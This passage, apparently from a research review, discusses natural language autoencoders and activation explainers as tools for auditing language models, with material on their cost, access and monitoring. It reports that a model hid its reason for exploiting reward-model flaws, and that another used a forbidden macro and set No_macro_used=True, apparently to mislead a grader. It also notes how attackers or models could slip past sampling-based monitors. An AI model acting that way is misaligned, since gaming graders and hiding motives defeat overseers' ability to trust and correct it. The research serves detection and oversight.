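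Asking the target model afterwards whether it had been in a test would be simpler, but the model could reconsider the whole conversation and form a suspicion it didn't have at the time, or it could lie. An AV receives only one activation, so it has less opportunity to reconsider the conversation, and its training gives it no incentive to conceal what the target might conceal.

### Searching for a hidden motive

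The most practical comparison is between investigators with and without an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the copy of Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed flaws in reward models. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such flaws, and it learned to act on 47 of them while hiding the reason. For example, it put chocolate in recipes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as an agent investigating the model. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew of these flaws as a documented phenomenon. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

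NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because those agents soon found the documents about the Oxford study. SAEs didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. NLAs mainly helped agents connect the odd behaviours they found to a common cause, and didn't significantly raise the number of behaviours they found.

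This result shows that a similar agent would not have found the motive as often just by talking to the model. But the AV's own knowledge may have helped, because the AV started as a copy of the altered model and so had already learned about the Oxford study. When it received an activation from a recipe with chocolate, it could have recalled the study without reading it from the activation. The SAE had no such knowledge, so the comparison between the two tools is uneven.

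This hardly matters to an investigator, since the knowledge in the copy's weights came from the target, but it does affect the claim that the activation contained the motive. The best evidence for that claim is that NLA explanations for a later layer of the same model didn't mention reward models. If the AV had relied only on knowledge in its weights, the choice of layer shouldn't have made such a difference.

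Karvonen and colleagues suggest why tools succeed in investigations like this one and fail in CHIVE. Fine-tuning a model for a narrow purpose leaves traces unrelated to the current prompt, so an investigator can look for concepts that appear in the explanations but not in the conversation. Mentions of reward-model bias were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn, before the assistant had written anything. With naturally occurring behaviour, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, and it does not stand out in the explanation.

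### Steering with edited explanations

If an explanation describes something the target uses, steering with an edited version of the explanation should change the target's behaviour. In the rhyming couplet, this worked about half the time. Even when the steering was strong enough to eliminate "rabbit", fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", and some no longer made sense.

The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made that word more likely. The experiment with rewarded and penalised numbers avoids this problem because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The edit also had more effect than a random vector. But Opus 4.6's behaviour in this set-up depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

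A random vector may be too weak a baseline. In the mathematics experiments, Gemma had to find the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. It answered 561, and the explanation mentioned pseudoprimes, composite numbers that pass some tests for primes. Correcting the explanation and steering with the difference changed the answer to 6, the correct answer. But across 65 problems, vectors built from each problem's own explanation corrected 11 answers, while vectors from other problems corrected 10. Steering with almost any vector from roughly the right region may be enough to change some wrong answers.

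Steering also depends more on the AR than on the AV. The AR can turn any text into a vector, including a guess that the next line will end in "rabbit", written by someone who has seen only the first line of the couplet. If editing that guess steered Opus 4.6 equally well, the experiment would show that the AR can convert text into the direction that separates rabbits from mice, but not that the AV had read the plan from the activation.

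## How do cost, speed and access decide which explaining model is used?

Researchers write a feature's label once and can reuse it on any text, but an NLA has to generate a new explanation for every activation. This difference affects the total cost more than the price of any particular language model does. Access narrows the choice further, because outsiders can't read a closed model's activations.

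### The price of labelling features

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated the cost of interpreting 1.5 million features from GPT-2 SAEs:

| Method | Total | Per feature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's method with Llama 3.1 | \$1,300 | 0.09 cents |
| EleutherAI's method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | \$8,500 | 0.57 cents |
| Earlier methods | about \$200,000 | 13 cents |

Claude cost 6.5 times as much as Llama and produced somewhat better explanations. The earlier methods cost more than 20 times as much as Claude, so the choice of method had a larger effect on cost than the choice of model.

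Most of that gap probably comes from simulation scoring. The next table gives EleutherAI's figures for each step, with prices from 30 July 2024. The times are for a compressed version of Llama 3 70B on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. Each scoring row covers five test passages.

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds | GPT-4o mini, per million features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per million features |
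|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an explanation | 963 | 30 | 3.1 | \$160 | \$3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | 778 | 12 | 4.3 | \$125 | \$2,540 |
| Simulation | 24,075 | 1,598 | 73.9 | \$4,700 | \$96,000 |

Simulation costs about 38 times as much as detection or fuzzing. It is also much slower, partly because EleutherAI used extra software to force the answers into a fixed format. One GPU processing 1.5 million features one at a time would need 55 days to write the explanations and three and a half years to score them by simulation.

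The headline total seems to include very little testing. With Claude, writing and one round of scoring come to \$5,940 per million features, or about \$8,900 for 1.5 million, which is close to EleutherAI's \$8,500. That pays for five test passages per feature. In its own experiments, EleutherAI used 70 passages for detection and another 70 for fuzzing, or 28 rounds of five. With that much testing, the scorer costs far more than the explainer:

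| Explainer | Scorer | Writing | Scoring | Total per million features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | \$160 | \$3,500 | \$3,660 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | \$3,400 | \$3,500 | \$6,900 |
| GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | \$160 | \$71,120 | \$71,280 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | \$3,400 | \$71,120 | \$74,520 |

It therefore makes sense to pair a strong explainer with a cheap scorer, as long as the scorer is good enough to apply the explanations. Testing more passages per round could also make scoring cheaper than the table shows, because about 725 of the 778 input tokens are instructions repeated in every round.

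These prices are more than two years old, but the token counts are still useful. If a provider charges $p_{\text{in}}$ per input token and $p_{\text{out}}$ per output token, one explanation costs

$$963\,p_{\text{in}} + 30\,p_{\text{out}}$$

A newer model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes out its reasoning before each explanation. At \$1 per million input tokens and \$5 per million output tokens, for example, a million explanations would cost about \$1,100. If the model first wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each feature, and the provider charged for them as output, the cost would rise to about \$6,100.

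For some features, a list of tokens could replace an explanation written by a language model. EleutherAI looked for such features, which respond to a few specific tokens whatever the context. It selected features with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations, placed each token in a sentence with 19 random tokens, and checked whether the feature was still active. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers passed this test.

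For the rest, EleutherAI suggests working in stages. Models would first explain their own features with a method such as Patchscopes. Researchers would then compare these explanations with ones written from passages, and use expensive agents only where the two disagree.

### The price of an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the Gemma 3 27B NLA with reinforcement learning for 1.5 days on 16 H100 graphics processors, or 576 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of \$3 per GPU-hour, that is about \$1,700, which a university group could afford. The figure doesn't include the warm start, the summaries that Opus 4.5 wrote for it, or failed runs. Training costs more for larger target models, because the AV is as large as the target and the AR is more than half that size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training an NLA for the largest models may take too much compute and time.

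In the Qwen3-8B runs in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, scores rose mostly in the first 100 of 500 reinforcement learning iterations. Stopping there would save four-fifths of that training, but the NLAs were still getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts at that point.

Using an NLA is the bigger problem because it generates so much text. The Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens per activation, so a model as large as the target has to generate about 5 million tokens to explain every token of a 10,000-token transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider transcripts of about this length the practical limit. They also rule out explaining every token during a production model's reinforcement learning. An SAE or a probe might be usable during that training, because it applies a few simple operations to each activation and writes no text.

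By comparison, labelling all the features of an SAE with 131,000 directions takes about 3.9 million output tokens, at 30 per label, which is fewer than one full NLA reading of a 10,000-token transcript takes. The explainer also has to read about 126 million tokens of examples, but it can process those in parallel, whereas it has to generate output tokens one at a time. Once the labels exist, researchers can apply them to any number of transcripts with little more compute than running the SAE takes, but they lose the NLA's ability to describe a whole activation in sentences.

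Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give these figures in tokens, not seconds. In EleutherAI's timings, a large model on a single older GPU produced about ten tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token explanation takes around 50 seconds. Newer hardware is faster, and a server can generate many explanations at once, so this rough estimate does not apply to Anthropic's systems.

Extra hardware doesn't remove the delay for a single explanation. If the AV writes at the same speed as the target, the target will have produced another 500 tokens by the time the explanation of one token is complete, and an agent could have run a command in that time. An NLA could still help review an action afterwards, or beforehand if the system can wait.

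Shorter explanations reduce both the cost and the delay. The verbalizers that Anthropic's researchers released for open models write 130 tokens on average and never more than 150, according to Torrielli and colleagues. The next table shows how much output a 10,000-token transcript requires at each length:

| What the AV explains | Explanations | Output at 500 tokens each | Output at 130 tokens each |
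|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,300,000 |
| 5% of tokens | 500 | 250,000 | 65,000 |
| Averages over 64 tokens | 157 | 78,500 | 20,400 |
| 50 random tokens | 50 | 25,000 | 6,500 |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 50 random tokens per transcript when they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. This takes little compute but can easily miss something brief. If a thought shows up in the explanations of 5% of the tokens, a sample of 50 misses it about 8% of the time. If it shows up in 1%, the sample misses it 61% of the time.

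### Choosing which tokens to explain

Torrielli and colleagues investigated whether an auditor can pick better tokens before generating any explanations. They had the four released verbalizers explain every token of their transcripts, which produced 4.7 million explanations and roughly 600 million tokens of text. They then used DeepSeek V4 Flash to label whether each explanation, taken by itself, was about the threat under investigation, such as a hidden instruction or a lie. These labels let them check which ways of ranking tokens would have found the relevant explanations.

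They compared 13 signals, all from running the target once over the transcript, with a much simpler ranking based on the structure of the chat. One signal measures how uncertain the target is about the next token, and another measures how strongly a few entries dominate the activation. The ranking uses a token's position, whether the token belongs to the system message, a user's message or a reply, and where it falls among the formatting tokens just before the reply.

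The structural ranking did better than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and target, and it doesn't even require running the target. The following results are for explaining 5% of the tokens. They show how often the auditor finds enough relevant explanations, as a percentage of how often that happens when the verbalizer explains every token:

| Dataset | Threat | At least one, by structure | At least one, at random | At least three, by structure |
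|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | inserted instructions | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| *Taboo* models | a secret word | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust | attacks written by people | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Liars' Bench | lies by the target | 81.3% | – | – |

The Tensor Trust results provide little evidence about the ranking, because 68% to 86% of explanations in that dataset are relevant. The prompts tell the target to protect an access code, so the explanations mention the code even when nobody is attacking. In Liars' Bench, only 1% to 2% of explanations are relevant, and the evidence is spread over the whole conversation.

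Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting claims that recur across tokens, but an auditor who relies on only 5% of the tokens often can't check whether a claim recurs. In the *Taboo* dataset, requiring three relevant explanations instead of one lowers the success rate from 95.8% to 56.8%. An auditor who follows the recommendation therefore has to generate more explanations.

These numbers may also understate how hard the method is to use on a new threat. Torrielli and colleagues trained the structural ranking on relevance judgments for every token in four-fifths of the transcripts, so they had to generate the expensive explanations first. Each dataset also puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, which a structural ranking can learn. An attacker who knew about the ranking could try to put the instructions elsewhere.

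The transcripts were also short, with a median length between 74 and 264 tokens depending on the dataset, so 5% was only about 4 to 13 explanations. Torrielli and colleagues haven't tested the method on long agent transcripts, where the savings would matter most.

Signals from the target model can also mislead an auditor. High uncertainty about the next token marks the relevant places when a model is withholding a secret word, but low uncertainty marks them when instructions have been inserted, because the model easily predicts their fluent text. An auditor who assumes the wrong direction would do worse than one who chooses tokens at random.

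Some signals also rank an uninformative token first. In seven of the ten combinations where relevant explanations were rare, the token that the best single signal ranked first never had a relevant explanation. This was often the first token of the transcript or another token where a few entries dominate the activation regardless of the text. Combining two signals usually fixed this for the *Taboo* models, but the structural ranking did better overall. With eight explanations per transcript, 49% of its choices were relevant across those ten combinations, compared with 39% for pairs of signals and 19% for random tokens.

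### Averaging activations over a window

An auditor can also cover a transcript by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and explaining only the average. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* defines the average over a window of $w$ tokens that ends at token $t$ as

$$\bar h^{(w)}(t) = \frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h(t-i)}{\lVert h(t-i)\rVert}$$

Scaling each activation to length 1 first stops an unusually long one from dominating the average.

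Averaging weakens information that is present at only one token, but it can strengthen information that many tokens share. A simple model shows why. Suppose that $m$ of the $w$ tokens in a window carry the same signal, and that every token also carries unrelated content of the same strength. The average contains $m/w$ of the signal. The unrelated contents partly cancel, which leaves about $1/\sqrt w$ of their original strength. The ratio of signal to unrelated content is then

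$$\frac{m/w}{1/\sqrt w} = \frac{m}{\sqrt w}$$

In the table, one signal is present at a single token and the other throughout a passage of 16 tokens:

| Window | Signal at one token | Signal at 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 1 |

Real activations are less tidy because nearby tokens share a lot of content, but the researchers' results with Qwen3-8B follow the same pattern. NLA explanations mention a secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, and wider windows steadily reduced the chance of finding it. When Qwen had invented a result, explanations of any token in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal the invention. Wider windows helped there until they extended beyond the passage, so no single width is best for every kind of audit.

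An ordinary NLA is trained only on single activations, so averages are unfamiliar inputs. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained a *multiscale* NLA. Three-quarters of its training examples were single-token activations, and the rest were averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens, which the AR had to reconstruct. With wide windows, this NLA was better at finding secret words and reporting injected concepts than a version not trained on averages. With single tokens, it did about as well on most tests and better on secret words, though the researchers don't know why. They didn't include multiscale training in their improved NLA, so it is unclear how well it would combine with their other changes, such as rewards for true claims.

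The main drawback of explaining activations averaged over 64 tokens is that the explanation may not show which token an idea, such as deception, came from. An auditor could start with wide windows and then explain single tokens in the suspicious ones, but this would miss anything too brief to show up in the average.

### Smaller explainers and simpler training

Researchers who run a small explainer themselves avoid a provider's charges, but training it costs money. The training database for Transluce's 8B explainer took about 23 million explanations to build, at 25 attempts per description. At EleutherAI's price for the ordinary GPT-4o mini, generating them would cost roughly \$3,700, excluding scoring. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Transluce's prompts differed in length and fine-tuned models may cost more. The explainer was also trained on data from one target model,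 so researchers who switch to another may have to repeat much of the work.

Explainers that receive a feature's direction as a vector, such as SAEVerbalizer, don't have to process the 963 tokens of instructions and examples in EleutherAI's prompt. But they must be able to interpret the target model's vectors, which is easiest for a copy of that model.

Activation oracles can instead be trained with *PastLens*, which takes less compute than NLA training. The oracle receives an activation from ordinary text and learns to reproduce the preceding 1 to 50 tokens, with the number chosen at random. The text supplies the correct answers, so this training needs no AR, reinforcement learning or summaries from another model. A second, shorter phase then teaches the oracle to answer questions.

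Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles this way from Opus 4.6, using between 16,000 and 3 million sequences. These oracles often did about as well as ones that started from an NLA's verbalizer, and took less compute to train. But more training sometimes made them worse. The CoT Hints evaluation asks about black squares next to multiple-choice answers, and after 2 or 3 million sequences, the oracles responded with attempted reconstructions of the preceding text instead of answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLA training isn't currently the most practical way to get a good oracle.

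An oracle can also take less compute to use, because the answer to a yes/no question is much shorter than an NLA explanation. But the researcher has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied early versions of Opus 4.6 that switched to Russian, and found it hard to imagine a question to an oracle that would have led them to the discovery they made with an NLA. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with a model may therefore still need an NLA.

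### What outsiders can explain

A company that sells access to a closed model normally lets customers send and receive text, but not read activations. The methods require different kinds of access:

| Task | Access to the target | Access to the model that does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a feature from passages | activations | text |
| Detection and fuzzing | activations | text |
| Simulation, in its efficient form | activations | probabilities for every token of the prompt |
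| Activation oracle or NLA | activations | weights, so that researchers can insert a vector |
| Judging a finished explanation | none | text |

A closed model can explain the features of an open one, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have done for features on Neuronpedia. Without access to token probabilities, though, simulation takes nearly five times as many input tokens. A closed model can also refuse a request, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes did when judging explanations. An explainer that refused might leave some features about weapons or crime unexplained.

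Outsiders can't access the activations of closed models, so independent research on NLAs uses open targets such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Even Bazzani and Mossing, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, used Qwen3-8B.

Publishing the weights of Anthropic's Claude NLAs would reveal most of what makes Claude valuable, because both halves of each NLA started as copies of the target model. A company could instead run the NLA itself and return only the explanations. Neuronpedia already does this for open models, on a web page where anyone can generate explanations.

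Even when the models are open, the larger NLAs need expensive hardware. The AV for Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 142 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the target model takes up almost as much. Torrielli and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments on Llama 3.3 70B might require up to four NVIDIA B200 processors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and the NLAs for four open models. Much of the criticism of NLAs, including Dingeto's claim-by-claim audit and Zhang and Turner's experiment with false summaries, depends on this release. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same tests on the Claude NLAs, so it is unclear whether the low share of grounded claims for Qwen also applies to Opus.

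Anthropic's most striking findings are also the hardest for outsiders to check. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and defined the variable `No_macro_used=True`. The NLA explanations described this variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader. Anthropic also used NLAs to find cases in which Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader during training. Outside readers can judge from the script alone whether the account of the macro is plausible, but they can't generate more explanations, try nearby tokens or see how often unrelated transcripts produce similar explanations.

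Some outsiders are now getting more access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the independent assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints and training data, depending on what each assessor needs. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor training runs.

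thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Publication has limits too. Apollo says OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Such agreements allow a second group to examine a closed model, though other researchers still can't repeat the analysis.

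### When a model changes or disappears

If a provider withdraws a model, researchers can keep and retest the explanations it wrote, but they can't use it to explain new features. If one model labelled part of a feature dictionary in 2024 and another finished it in 2026, the labels could differ in style, and a difference between two groups of features could come from the change of explainer.

Losing a scorer is worse, because scores from different scorers aren't on the same scale. EleutherAI suggested estimating a calibration curve between them, which researchers would have to do while both scorers are still available. Scoring 500 explanations on 140 passages each would cost about \$36 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its 2024 price, so there is little reason to skip the calibration.

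Open weights largely solve this problem, since anyone can store a copy. They also let researchers move to another provider or their own hardware if prices rise. But the weights alone don't guarantee the same results. EleutherAI ran a compressed version of Llama 3 70B, which may write slightly different explanations from the full one. Even with the same model, tiny numerical differences in the computation can change a result, as they did in the experiment with rewarded even numbers. A study that reports only a model's name therefore leaves out details others may need, such as the numerical precision, software and sampling settings.

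### Monitoring models in training and in use

Anthropic's interpretability team is moving towards work that would increase demand for such tools. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

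Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly, and wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens in training and deployment. Using an NLA to explain every token would take far too much compute. A more realistic system would run a probe or an SAE on every token and send only the suspicious ones to an NLA. If one token in 10,000 were suspicious and each explanation were 500 tokens long, the NLA would generate only 5% as many tokens as the target model.

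Such a system would lose part of what makes NLAs useful. A probe looks for a property that researchers chose in advance, so the NLA would never receive the activations behind a problem nobody had thought of. Also sending the NLA a small random sample of activations would help find common problems, but rarely brief or unusual ones.

NLAs are better suited to another of the team's priorities, investigating incidents such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Lindsey says the need for such investigations is growing, and that they often seek to establish what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator who already has the transcript and knows roughly where the model went wrong may need only a few hundred explanations, few enough to check by other methods.
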